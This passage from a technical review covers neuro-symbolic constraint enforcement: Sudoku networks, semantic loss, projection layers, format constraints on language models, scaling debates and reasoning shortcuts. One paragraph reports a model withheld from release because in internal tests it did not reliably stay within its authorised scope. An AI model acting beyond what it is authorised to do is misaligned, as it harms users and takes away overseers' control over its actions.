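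Low-energy grids tended to be correct, but low energy doesn't guarantee that a grid obeys the rules. A program could instead test all 4,096 grids and return one that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits. Any such grid is the solution, so this method would solve every puzzle that the energy method solves, and possibly more. If no grid passed, the program would report a failure rather than return a wrong grid.

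Kong and colleagues contrast these networks with NeurASP, a 2020 system in which a network only reads the digits from an image and a logic solver fills in the grid. They report that after NeurASP trained on 25 examples, every grid it completed satisfied the rules, while RRN needed 216,000 examples. The comparison is uneven because RRN had to learn the rules that NeurASP was given, but Kong and colleagues regard this difference as the point of the comparison. If the network misreads a digit, the solver may still return a valid solution to a different puzzle, or it may find that no solution exists.

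A network given the rules in advance can still settle on an answer that breaks them. In *Solving Sudoku Using Oscillatory Neural Networks*, Porfir, Haverkort and colleagues (2025) wrote the rules into the connections between oscillators instead of learning the connections from examples. These connections push the oscillators towards a valid grid, but the network can come to rest before it reaches one. It performed well on puzzles with up to 20 blank cells and worse on those with more. Even the easiest puzzles in AKOrN's training data have 39 blanks.

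## What enforcement costs in accuracy and computation

Enforcement at test time replaces every forbidden answer with an allowed one. The replacement can be less accurate than the original, and finding it can take far more computation than running the network.

### When a correction improves accuracy

Wang and colleagues analyse methods that subtract a fixed amount, μ, from the network's score for each forbidden output. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so the subtraction multiplies each forbidden output's weight by e<sup>−μ</sup> before the rescaling. If μ is 1, forbidden outputs keep about 37% of their weight at that stage. Strict enforcement corresponds to an infinite μ, which leaves them no weight.

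Let V be the average probability that the network gives to forbidden outputs, and V₀ the share of inputs whose true label breaks the rule. Theorem 4.3 says that some positive μ lowers the expected cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label) if and only if V is greater than V₀. It also gives a minimum for the gain:

reduction in cross-entropy ≥ V × (1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>) − μ × V₀

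The bound comes from averaging the change in loss over all inputs. For an input whose forbidden outputs have a total probability of v, the subtraction shrinks the sum of all probabilities from 1 to 1 − v(1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>), and the rescaling divides by this new sum. An admissible true label therefore gains probability, and its loss falls by at least v(1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>). If the true label is forbidden, the rescaling lowers its loss by the same amount, but the subtraction raises it by μ.

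Suppose the network's average violation V is 0.05 and the rule has exceptions for 1% of inputs, so V₀ is 0.01. With μ at 1, the gain is at least 0.05 × 0.632 − 0.01, or about 0.022. With μ at 6, the formula gives −0.010, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. The exact gain is largest when the average probability that the corrected network gives to forbidden outputs equals V₀, the share of true labels that break the rule. A developer can estimate V by running the network and V₀ by counting labelled examples that break the rule.

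If the true label breaks the rule, a system with strict enforcement can't return it, however clear the input is, and the cross-entropy for that input is infinite. The effect on accuracy is less extreme. Suppose a network predicts forbidden outputs for 5% of inputs, and a fifth of those predictions are correct. Strict enforcement turns these correct answers, 1% of the total, into errors. The other 4% were already wrong, so accuracy stays the same if enforcement replaces a quarter of them with correct answers.

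When a rule has no exceptions, strict enforcement of this kind can't raise the cross-entropy, but other corrections can still reduce accuracy. For example, repairing the road-scene predictions with the fewest possible changes made every detector less accurate, even though no labelled box broke the rules.

### Why training through a layer can favour violations

For a rule without exceptions, Wang and colleagues show that strict enforcement lowers the cross-entropy by exactly the average semantic loss. Training through an enforcing layer therefore minimises cross-entropy minus semantic loss, while training with a penalty minimises cross-entropy plus a multiple of semantic loss. The two methods can prefer different networks, as in this invented example with a single input:

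| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct output | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability of wrong but admissible outputs | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Probability of forbidden outputs | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Loss in ordinary training | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Loss with a penalty (ρ = 1) | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| Loss through an enforcing layer | 0.59 | 0.15 |

Wang and colleagues say that training through the layer encourages violations. More precisely, the loss does not penalize them, because it depends only on how the network divides probability among the admissible outputs. Network B does this much better, giving the correct output a probability of 0.86 after the layer removes the forbidden ones, against 0.56 for A.

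Without the layer, B would usually break the rule. This matters if a team later drops the layer to save time or copies the weights into another product, or if a software fault bypasses the layer. The low violation rate applies only to the complete system, so the developer has to measure the network again without the layer. In *Casper*'s test on game maps, networks that lost their layer after training were not clearly worse than ordinary ones, possibly because Casper's training also includes a term that discourages violations.

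A developer can combine a penalty with enforcement, but the penalty can remove the accuracy gain that enforcement would otherwise bring. If training has already pushed the network's violation below V₀, no positive μ will lower the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens once ρ, the weight on the penalty, reaches 1/(V₀ − u), where u is the lowest violation that any network in the class can achieve. With V₀ at 0.01 and u at 0, the threshold is 100. The developer may still want strict enforcement for safety, but it will raise the cross-entropy.

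The penalty also has to use the network's output before the layer changes it. Strict enforcement reduces every network's violation to zero, so a penalty computed afterward would be the same for all of them.

### A negative result from 2017

In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) tried to make constraints hold exactly during training. They looked for weights that would make the network satisfy the constraints on every training image, without adding a layer to enforce them. They hoped this would work better than penalties and spare developers from choosing penalty weights.

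The network estimated the 3D positions of 17 body joints from a single photograph. Six rules required symmetry, for example that the left and right forearms have the same length. At each training step, the method replaced the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations, then solved a large system of linear equations to find a change in the weights that satisfied the approximations.

A penalty combined with Adam, a standard training algorithm, gave the best results. The best hard-constraint version came close, but it didn't satisfy the rules exactly, even on the training images. Penalty training took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds per step, while the hard-constraint methods took 3 to 103 seconds.

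Márquez-Neila and colleagues give two connected reasons. The method could handle the constraints for only a small batch of images at each step, so a change that satisfied one batch could break the rules for an earlier one. Many of the constraints also became nearly identical once the method replaced them with straight-line approximations. For example, two lines that are 0.1 apart near the current point, with slopes that differ by 0.01, cross 10 units away. Solving for both constraints moves the weights to that distant crossing point, where the approximations no longer hold.

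An experiment reproduced the problem with a million variables and 200 similar but slightly incompatible constraints, using 20 random constraints at each step. The penalty method improved steadily and then settled, while the hard-constraint method moved erratically and satisfied the constraints less well.

Later methods avoid these difficulties. A constraint layer corrects each output separately, so correcting one pose can't undo the correction to another. For body poses, the layer would have to apply six rules to 51 coordinates, instead of finding one set of weights that satisfies the rules for thousands of images. The symmetry rules are nonlinear, however, so a layer like HardNet++ would satisfy them only to within a small tolerance. Ramirez and colleagues recommend Lagrange multipliers, which are applied during training but don't require a system of equations. Each multiplier retains information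 from earlier batches and adds little computing time, but the method limits only the average violation.

### How a projection blocks gradients

Projection layers also pose a problem for training because they can return the same output for different predictions. *Casper* gives the example of a shape that must be yellow. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.3 to yellow and 0.5 to the leading colour, the layer changes them to 0.405 and 0.395. It would return the same numbers for 0.2 and 0.6.

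The loss therefore doesn't change when the network moves probability between these two colours, so the gradient is zero in the direction that would correct the network's mistake. The same happens with the two motors that share a power supply. Projection onto the limit of 4 turns both (3, 2) and (4, 3) into (2.5, 1.5), so the loss doesn't train the network to reduce the total.

*Casper* restores the missing gradient by adding a term to the loss:

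(λ / 2) × ‖layer's output − network's output‖²

For the coloured shape, the slope of this term is −0.105λ for yellow and +0.105λ for the leading colour, so training raises the yellow score and lowers the leading colour's score by the same amount. The paper proves that this correction acts only in the directions that the projection blocks, so it doesn't interfere with the gradient that the projection lets through.

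The term is zero whenever the layer doesn't change the network's output, so it also penalizes outputs that need correction. Its use adds another weight, λ, to choose. The benefit was small on the game maps, where the share of paths with the lowest total weight rose from 77.5% to 78.7% on the smaller grid and from 11.0% to 12.1% on the larger one. The second gain is within the variation between runs. All paths were valid with or without the term, because the layer guarantees validity.

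### Why some rules are expensive to enforce

Checking an output against a list of clauses is fast, but other tasks can be much harder. The table gives standard results for propositional rules. The last column covers rule sets in which every rule forbids two labels from appearing together, such as red and green for the same traffic light.

| Task | Where a system needs it | Any set of rules | Only "not both" rules |
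|---|---|---|---|
| Find any admissible output | Fallbacks | NP-complete | Trivial, since predicting no labels obeys every rule |
| Find the most probable admissible output | Repair at test time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Add up the probability of all admissible outputs | Semantic loss, probabilistic layers | #P-hard | #P-hard |

These results describe the worst case. The road-scene repairs, for example, took only milliseconds. Marra and colleagues warn against concluding from the hardness results that symbolic methods can't scale.

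Compiling the rules into a circuit before training helps only if the circuit stays small, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Marra and colleagues note that compiling, storing and repeatedly evaluating the circuit can then take a lot of time or memory, or become impossible. Rearranging the circuit to suit graphics processors makes each evaluation faster but doesn't keep the circuit small.

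Rules are easier to handle when each label interacts with only a few others. *Casper* measures this with the conflict width. In the layer's fixed order, each variable has a number of earlier variables linked to it, either directly by a rule or indirectly through later variables. The conflict width is the largest of these numbers. For r rules about n variables with at most k values each, compilation takes time proportional to at most

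(r + n) × k<sup>width + 1</sup>

Suppose 100 yes-or-no labels form a chain, with one rule linking each label to the next. The width is 1, and the formula gives about 800. If rules instead link every pair of labels, the width is 99, and the last factor alone is about 10³⁰.

The order of the variables also matters. If one label shares a rule with each of 20 others, and those 20 share no rules with each other, setting that label first gives a width of 1. Setting it last instead raises the width to 20 and the last factor from 4 to about 2 million.

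The way a developer writes the rules can also help with scaling. If each digit has its own yes-or-no label, the rule "exactly one of ten digits" links every pair of labels. *Casper* avoids these links by using one variable with ten values. The paper says the earlier layer CCN+ fails to scale because it uses separate yes-or-no labels.

For numerical outputs, efficient algorithms can find the nearest point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Allowing "or" between the inequalities or requiring whole-number outputs makes the general problem NP-hard. Even when this projection is tractable, it can be too slow if a layer repeats it often. When *Casper* solved its projections with a general-purpose optimiser, each pass through the training data for sums of 256 digits took 815 seconds, compared with 62 seconds with a faster formula. At 1,024 digits, the optimiser timed out.

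### What approximation gives up

Some approximate methods calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that a rule holds. For the object that scored 0.60 for crossing, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist, a search might first find that the crossing rule is satisfied if the object is not crossing (a probability of 0.40) or is a crossing pedestrian (0.27). The rule then holds with a probability between 0.67 and 1. Finding the forbidden combination, which has a probability of 0.198, lowers the upper limit to 0.802. The search can stop when the limits are close enough or time runs out.

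Other methods provide no such limits. According to *Casper*, Scallop keeps only the most probable ways to derive an answer, so the rest contribute neither probability nor gradient. A-NeSI trains a second network to imitate the calculation, which adds that network's errors. In their AIhub article, Dierckx and colleagues combine lower and upper bounds because even an accurate estimate can produce the wrong gradients for training. In their tests, using only one bound sometimes gave better results on new data, but those results varied much more.

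A system can use approximations during training and still guarantee that its outputs obey the rules at test time. Marra and colleagues describe systems that train with local calculations, which take little compute, and then use an exact solver for each prediction. The solver ensures that the final output obeys the rules despite any errors from the approximation. But the solver may take too long in the worst case, so the system needs a fallback output that also obeys the rules.

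### Do format rules make language models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. The effect depended on the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test, and the paper suggests that limiting the possible answers reduces errors in classification.

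Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the conclusion on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* finds the rebuttal convincing for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It attributes most of that model's reported loss to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of an AI system to extract answers. But as its title indicates, it doesn't dismiss the original concern.

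*The Format Tax* separates two things that the argument had mixed together, which are asking for a format and enforcing it. These are the average results for six open models on mathematics, science and logic, with no hidden reasoning before the answer:

| Condition | Valid format (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7 | 57.3 |
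| Format requested and enforced by masking | 92.2 | 55.7 |

The request lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Sampling methods that correct for how masking distorts probabilities could therefore recover only a small part of the loss. The request often shortened answers, and correct answers most often became wrong when their length changed a lot.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. But enforcement greatly reduced GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in formats other than JSON. On mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points with masking and by 3 points without it. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation, probably because its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON. The older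 GPT-5-nano had no such drop, so developers have to test each combination of model and format.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that how much enforcement hurts performance depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. Fan tested 100 difficult mathematics problems with a detailed JSON schema, and also with a prompt that asked for the same information in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of a long prompt.

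| Model | Short prompt, free text (%) | Detailed prompt, prose (%) | Detailed prompt, JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192, its score rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and a higher one hardly helped, so its loss needs another explanation. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models may lose accuracy because they have to fit their intermediate steps into fields designed for other software.

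The evidence that strong models are unaffected is less secure. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the JSON test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service but doesn't establish this. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a net loss of seven problems out of 133, which could be due to chance. On easy problems, Fan found no significant effect for any model. This agrees with a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that, according to Fan, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

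Fan tested prompts and commercial interfaces, not masking with a grammar, but the results show how much the design of a schema matters. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the schema had room only for the answer, compared with 56.3% in free text. Adding one field for reasoning raised the score to 58.7%. *The Format Tax* cites a related proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that if a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and no reasoning before them, the model can solve only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model carry out longer calculations.

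Both papers therefore recommend letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. *The Format Tax* tested a second pass that only reformats a finished answer. Compared with answering directly in the format, the second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Hidden reasoning before the answer improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11.

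A mask on the final answer still guarantees its format, because other software reads only the answer. But the second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens. It can also introduce errors, as *Let Me Speak Freely?* found with the small model LLaMA 3 8B.

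## Whether larger models make enforced rules unnecessary

Developers use constraint layers, token masks and external checkers because they can't rely on a network to follow rules by itself. Larger models and better training might make these tools unnecessary. Kong and colleagues reject this view but call it the strongest objection to their own. They note that protein folding and code generation once seemed to need hand-built knowledge, until general-purpose networks trained on large amounts of data did better. A large enough network might likewise learn to follow rules by training on problems that a conventional solver has already solved. Models that reason before they answer can also notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

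### Evidence that scale helps

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 puzzles, most of them Sudoku variants with extra rules written in ordinary language. Seventy use the full nine-by-nine grid. In May 2025, the best model tested, o3-mini, solved 14% of the puzzles in a single response, including only two of the 70 full-size ones. When models had to commit to their digits step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits in a full-size grid before its first mistake. GPT-5, released later that year, solved 33% of the whole set, according to Kong and colleagues. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, gives GPT-5's score on the full-size puzzles as 25.7%.

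Giving a model more time to reason also helps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds. GPT-5.2 solved one puzzle with reasoning switched off and 81 at its highest reasoning setting.

More training data can have a similar effect. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, worked with a small language model that answers questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" They wanted its answers to obey rules such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal". They trained it on facts about seven subjects and tested it on 85 others. The table shows how often the model accepted a rule's conclusion after accepting its premise.

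| Share of the training facts used | Consistency after ordinary training | Consistency after training with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Putting the rules in the loss made the model more consistent when there were few facts, but ordinary training did just as well when there were many. In a separate test, where training used the rules and facts about their premises, semantic loss raised consistency to 0.99, compared with 0.91 when an external reasoner corrected the same model's answers at test time.

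Supporters of scale can also argue that rules written by people contain mistakes and miss exceptions. A network may learn to handle these cases from examples, but strict enforcement always gets them wrong. Once the network's violations are rarer than the errors in the rules, enforcement could do more harm than good.

### The refutation criterion

A violation rate below 1% on a preregistered benchmark outside the training distribution would refute Kong and colleagues' position. The system could reason at length and review its own answer, but it could not use a solver, checker or built-in rules. Preregistration means publishing the test and its scoring method before running it, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

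A fair test would need more detail than this, including the number of puzzles. A model with a true violation rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 puzzles without a violation, so even a perfect score on Sudoku-Bench wouldn't establish that its rate is below 1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 puzzles with no violations, or 1,000 with at most four.

The criterion also leaves open how to count refusals. If they don't count as violations, a cautious model could stay below 1% by answering only the easiest puzzles. If they do, the test measures the ability to solve puzzles as well as the tendency to break rules. A benchmark could avoid this problem by reporting the violation rate with and without refusals counted as violations, and by requiring models to answer a minimum share of the puzzles.

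### The closest results

No result described here meets the criterion, but specialised Sudoku networks have come closer since AKOrN reached 89.5% on puzzles with fewer given digits. Wizwand's *Sudoku Solving on Sudoku Hard*, an online leaderboard, lists a May 2026 score of 94.1% for BloGDiT. The leaderboard's scores for SATNet, RRN and IRED match those in the AKOrN paper's harder test, so it probably uses the same puzzles. If so, the best failure rate has fallen from 10.5% to 5.9%, which is still about six times the limit. The leaderboard gives only scores, so it doesn't show whether BloGDiT meets the other conditions. OR-Tools, a conventional solver, scored 100%.

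Small recursive networks instead process a puzzle in rounds, each starting from the result of the last, and training corrects the answer after each round. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that one such network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, solved 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a difficult collection, and that the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor with a few million weights, solved 87%. These scores are impressive for such small networks, but the training and test puzzles came from the same collection, so the scores don't measure performance under distribution shift.

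General language models were much further from the limit. GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% of Waugh's puzzles without help, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning had the best unaided score in the study, 27.3%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, so current figures are probably higher. These scores don't directly measure violation rates, because a model that returns no solution fails the puzzle without breaking a rule.

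The consistency score of 0.99 in Calanzone and colleagues' test is further from meeting the criterion than it looks, because it is calculated over individual rules rather than complete sets of answers. The test had about 2,000 rules for each subject. If 100 of them apply to a subject and each fails independently 1% of the time, the model breaks at least one rule on 63% of subjects. The external reasoner was also a weak baseline because it used a second neural network to detect conflicting answers. A program that applied the given rules directly could have removed every violation of them.

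### Unaided models and models with tools

A model that calls a solver can't meet the criterion, because Kong and colleagues count solver calls as symbolic integration. Waugh's results show how much a rule checker can change a model's score. In the second part of the study, models could make a move, ask for a check of the board, or start again. The checker identified which rule was broken, such as the rule against adjacent shaded cells, and where.

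| Model | Puzzles in both tests | Solved without tools (%) | Solved with the checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 84 | 20.2 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 84 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 30 | 0 | 30.0 |

The checker helped GPT-5.2 far more than it helped Claude with extended reasoning, which solved only four more puzzles with it. Models solved three of the 20 kinds of puzzle only when they had the checker.

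Even with it, GPT-5.2 left 44% of the puzzles unsolved. If the system released only boards that passed the final check, these failures would be missing answers rather than rule violations. Some may have technical causes, since timeouts and service errors affected 27.8% of GPT-5.2's runs on the first set of puzzles and 39.6% on a later set.

The check takes little computation, but repeated attempts by a large model are expensive. GPT-5.2 cost $9.74 per attempt at its highest setting. Across all models, half of the attempts took more than 17 minutes. Waugh included only puzzles that a conventional solver had confirmed to have a unique solution, so that solver had already solved every puzzle.

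Training can also combine learning with symbolic methods. Marra and colleagues point out that developers of the largest models already use solvers and proof checkers for feedback during training, as well as tools at test time. Waugh's database of more than 62,000 puzzles can also provide such feedback, since it can report broken rules after every move. Some of the progress of unaided models may therefore come from symbolic checks that developers later remove.

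### What the impossibility theorems prove

Kong and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot, even in principle, make enforced rules unnecessary. They cite *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which counts any program that returns an answer to every question as a language model, and any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination.

The proof lists a set of models, including each model at every stage of its training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and lists all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It constructs a task in which the correct answer to question sᵢ differs from the answers of models h₀ to hᵢ. Model h₀ therefore gets every question wrong, h₁ gets every question from s₁ onwards wrong, and so on, so every model in the list makes infinitely many errors.

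This establishes that each model fails on at least one task. Kong and colleagues present it as showing that a trained model will make errors on any computable task, and with non-negligible probability, but the theorem supports neither part of that claim. A program that always answers "yes" makes no errors on a task where "yes" is always correct. Tdoku, the Sudoku solver that Kong and colleagues recommend, solves Sudoku correctly, and it fits the theorem's broad definition of a language model if it reads and writes grids as text. The theorem therefore can't show that errors on Sudoku are unavoidable. It also applies to their own combination of network, checker and solver, which is a program too, so it gives no reason to prefer the combination to a network alone.

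Infinitely many errors can also be rare. Suppose the first question on the list is asked with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and every later one incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but the chance of it being asked a question it gets wrong is about one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They argue that frequent errors in practice are caused by a model's data or algorithms, not by the impossibility result.

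Suzuki and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove that scale will succeed, either. It shows that some amount of data would be enough in principle, but that amount could be far more than anyone can collect. The theorem also excludes cases in which real inputs follow a different distribution from the training data, which are the cases the refutation criterion is about.

Kong and colleagues' other theoretical argument is that in high dimensions, almost every test input requires a network to extrapolate beyond its training examples. But that would also be true of puzzles that resemble the training data, and the same networks solve 98% to 100% of those. Extrapolation in this sense therefore doesn't explain why they fail on puzzles with fewer given digits.

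### If violations became very rare

A future network that obeyed the rules in 99.99% of cases would easily meet the refutation criterion, but about 100 outputs in every million would still break a rule, and the average wouldn't show which ones. By Kong and colleagues' own reasoning, a network could meet the criterion and still need a checker wherever a single violation is unacceptable. The criterion tests whether neural networks can become reliable under distribution shift, not whether anyone can certify a particular answer.

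They also argue that a network can't gain this certainty by reviewing its own work, because the review relies on the same learned judgement that produced the mistake. That is a good reason not to treat a self-check as proof. Self-checking may still be useful, since GPT-5.2's improvement from one solved puzzle to 81 suggests that longer reasoning can prevent many errors.

Their economic argument is stronger than their theoretical one. A program could check a million completed Sudoku grids in under a second and find every violation, while training a much larger network to remove the last 100 violations would take far more computing. The two approaches also work well together, because a more reliable network needs the fallback solver less often. At AKOrN's accuracy on the harder puzzles, the system would need the solver for 10.5% of them, compared with one in 10,000 for the hypothetical network.

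This argument depends on having a rule that a program can check. Where nobody can write one, training may be the only way to influence the model's behaviour, and there is no easy alternative to using a larger model.

### Compliance with instructions

Most of the instructions people give to language models are of this kind. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions and using earlier information over several turns of a conversation. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.4 Pro led it with a score of 69.23. The best score on Tau3-Bench, which sets tasks in simulated retail and telecoms services, was 97.8%. A model can fail a task without breaking a rule, so neither score measures how often models break rules. But even the higher score is more than two points short of 100%, and newer models may have changed both figures.

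OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence from outside benchmarks. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A leading developer therefore judged the compliance of one of its most capable models too poor for release.

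The case concerns trained compliance with instructions, not a formal rule on outputs. It doesn't show that a constraint layer or checker would fail, or that a larger network would break the rules of Sudoku. "Stay within your authorised scope" is hard to turn into a logical formula because whether an action is in scope often depends on what the user meant. Developers can still enforce parts of it, for example with a program outside the model that blocks connections to any computer not on an approved list. But the list alone doesn't establish whether the user wanted the model to delete a file on an approved computer.

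More capable models also take on longer tasks, so the same level of reliability may no longer be enough. Suppose a model stays within its scope on 99.99% of its actions, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one breach is about 1% in a task with 100 actions and about 63% in a task with 10,000. If tasks become 100 times longer, the error rate per action has to fall by a factor of about 100 to keep the risk per task constant.

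## Whether an output that obeys the rule is right about the world

A system that never breaks a rule can still describe the world wrongly. A constraint layer or an external checker compares symbols, such as "crossing" and "pedestrian", with each other and cannot check them against the actual road. Marra and colleagues therefore hold that any guarantee requires formal rules that capture what the user wants and a network that uses each symbol with the meaning the rules assume. If either condition fails, a system can provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user intended.

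### Misread inputs

Some enforcement methods turn the scores of 0.60 for crossing, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist into "crossing, pedestrian". Suppose the object is a car turning at a junction, so none of the three labels applies. The network's prediction, "crossing" alone, had one wrong label, and the enforced output has two. The correct output, which has no labels, also obeys the rule, but the network gave it a lower probability than "crossing, pedestrian". As van Krieken and colleagues put it, a constraint specifies which combinations are possible but not which one is correct.

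The correction also hides the broken rule, which was evidence that the network hadn't recognised the object. The corrected output looks just like the description of a real pedestrian. A developer can keep the evidence by recording every correction.

A solver can't detect every misreading either. Here is a small Sudoku with the digits 1 to 4 and three blank cells:

```
1 _ 3 4
3 4 1 2
_ _ 4 3
4 3 2 1
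```

The puzzle's only solution has 1 2 3 4 in the first row and 2 1 4 3 in the third. If a network reads the 1 in the top left corner as a 2, the solver returns 2 1 3 4 and 1 2 4 3 in those rows instead. This grid also satisfies every rule, and the solver made no mistake, but it solved the misread puzzle rather than the original.

Some misreadings are easier to catch. If the network had read the 1 as a 3, the first row would have contained two 3s and the solver would have found no solution. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so finding none or several reveals an error. When the misread puzzle also has exactly one solution, the only way to find the error is to compare the clues with the page.

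### Symbols with the wrong meaning

A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and apply it consistently. This can happen when the training data contain the final answers but not the symbols that lead to them. Suppose a driving network learns from images labelled only "stop" or "go". It outputs two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed rule turns them into an action:

stop if and only if (pedestrian ∨ red light)

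Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true symbols. For a network that always gives the same output for the same true situation, this has a simple form. Let g be the true symbols, α(g) the symbols that the network outputs, and β the rule that turns symbols into an answer. Then α is a shortcut if

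β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g

Their work also gives a way to count shortcuts. In the driving example, only one combination of symbols leads to "go", so the network has to output neither symbol when the road is clear and the light isn't red. In each of the other three situations (a pedestrian, a red light, or both), the network can output any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, and 26 of them are shortcuts. Collecting more images wouldn't reduce this number, because the count already assumes that the training data include all four situations.

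One of the 26 networks outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never outputs "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues consider what happens if a developer reuses this network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Situation | Network's output | Action under the ordinary rule | Action under the emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
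|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian, no red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

In the second row, the ambulance drives towards the pedestrian, although its action follows correctly from the emergency rule and the network's symbols.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that shortcuts also undermine explanations and formal verification. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the system would give a red light as the reason. A verifier could prove that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian", but the proof wouldn't cover real pedestrians, because this network labels them "red light". They add that shortcuts are not an issue if a system only has to give accurate and admissible answers, but become an issue when someone changes the rules, reuses the symbols elsewhere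 or relies on the symbols to explain a decision.

Marra and colleagues describe a case with even less information. A network reads three images of digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule every time by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

This is the only shortcut if the network gives every image of the same digit the same label and the training data include every sum up to 9. Let φ(d) be the label for digit d. Since 0 + 0 = 0, φ(0) must be 0. Since 1 + 1 = 2, φ(2) must be 2 × φ(1), and continuing in this way gives φ(9) = 9 × φ(1). No label can exceed 9, so φ(1) is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, every label is 0, and if it is 1, every label is correct. In principle, one labelled image of any digit except 0 would therefore rule out the shortcut.

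Changing the enforcement method doesn't prevent shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that they affect constraint layers, relaxations and semantic loss alike. A method that rewards only right answers can't distinguish the correct symbols from wrong ones that also lead to the right answer.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three types of system. The first, DeepProbLog, uses a layer of probabilistic logic and can't return an answer that contradicts its rules. The second was networks trained with semantic loss, and the third was Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. One task was to report whether the sum of three bits was odd or even, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits.

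The researchers trained each type of system until they had 30 networks with nearly perfect answers, then checked the symbols. On the task with bits, every network had learned a shortcut. On the task with digits, 83% of the networks trained with semantic loss had learned one, as had 97% of those using DeepProbLog and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, no network of any type learned a shortcut.

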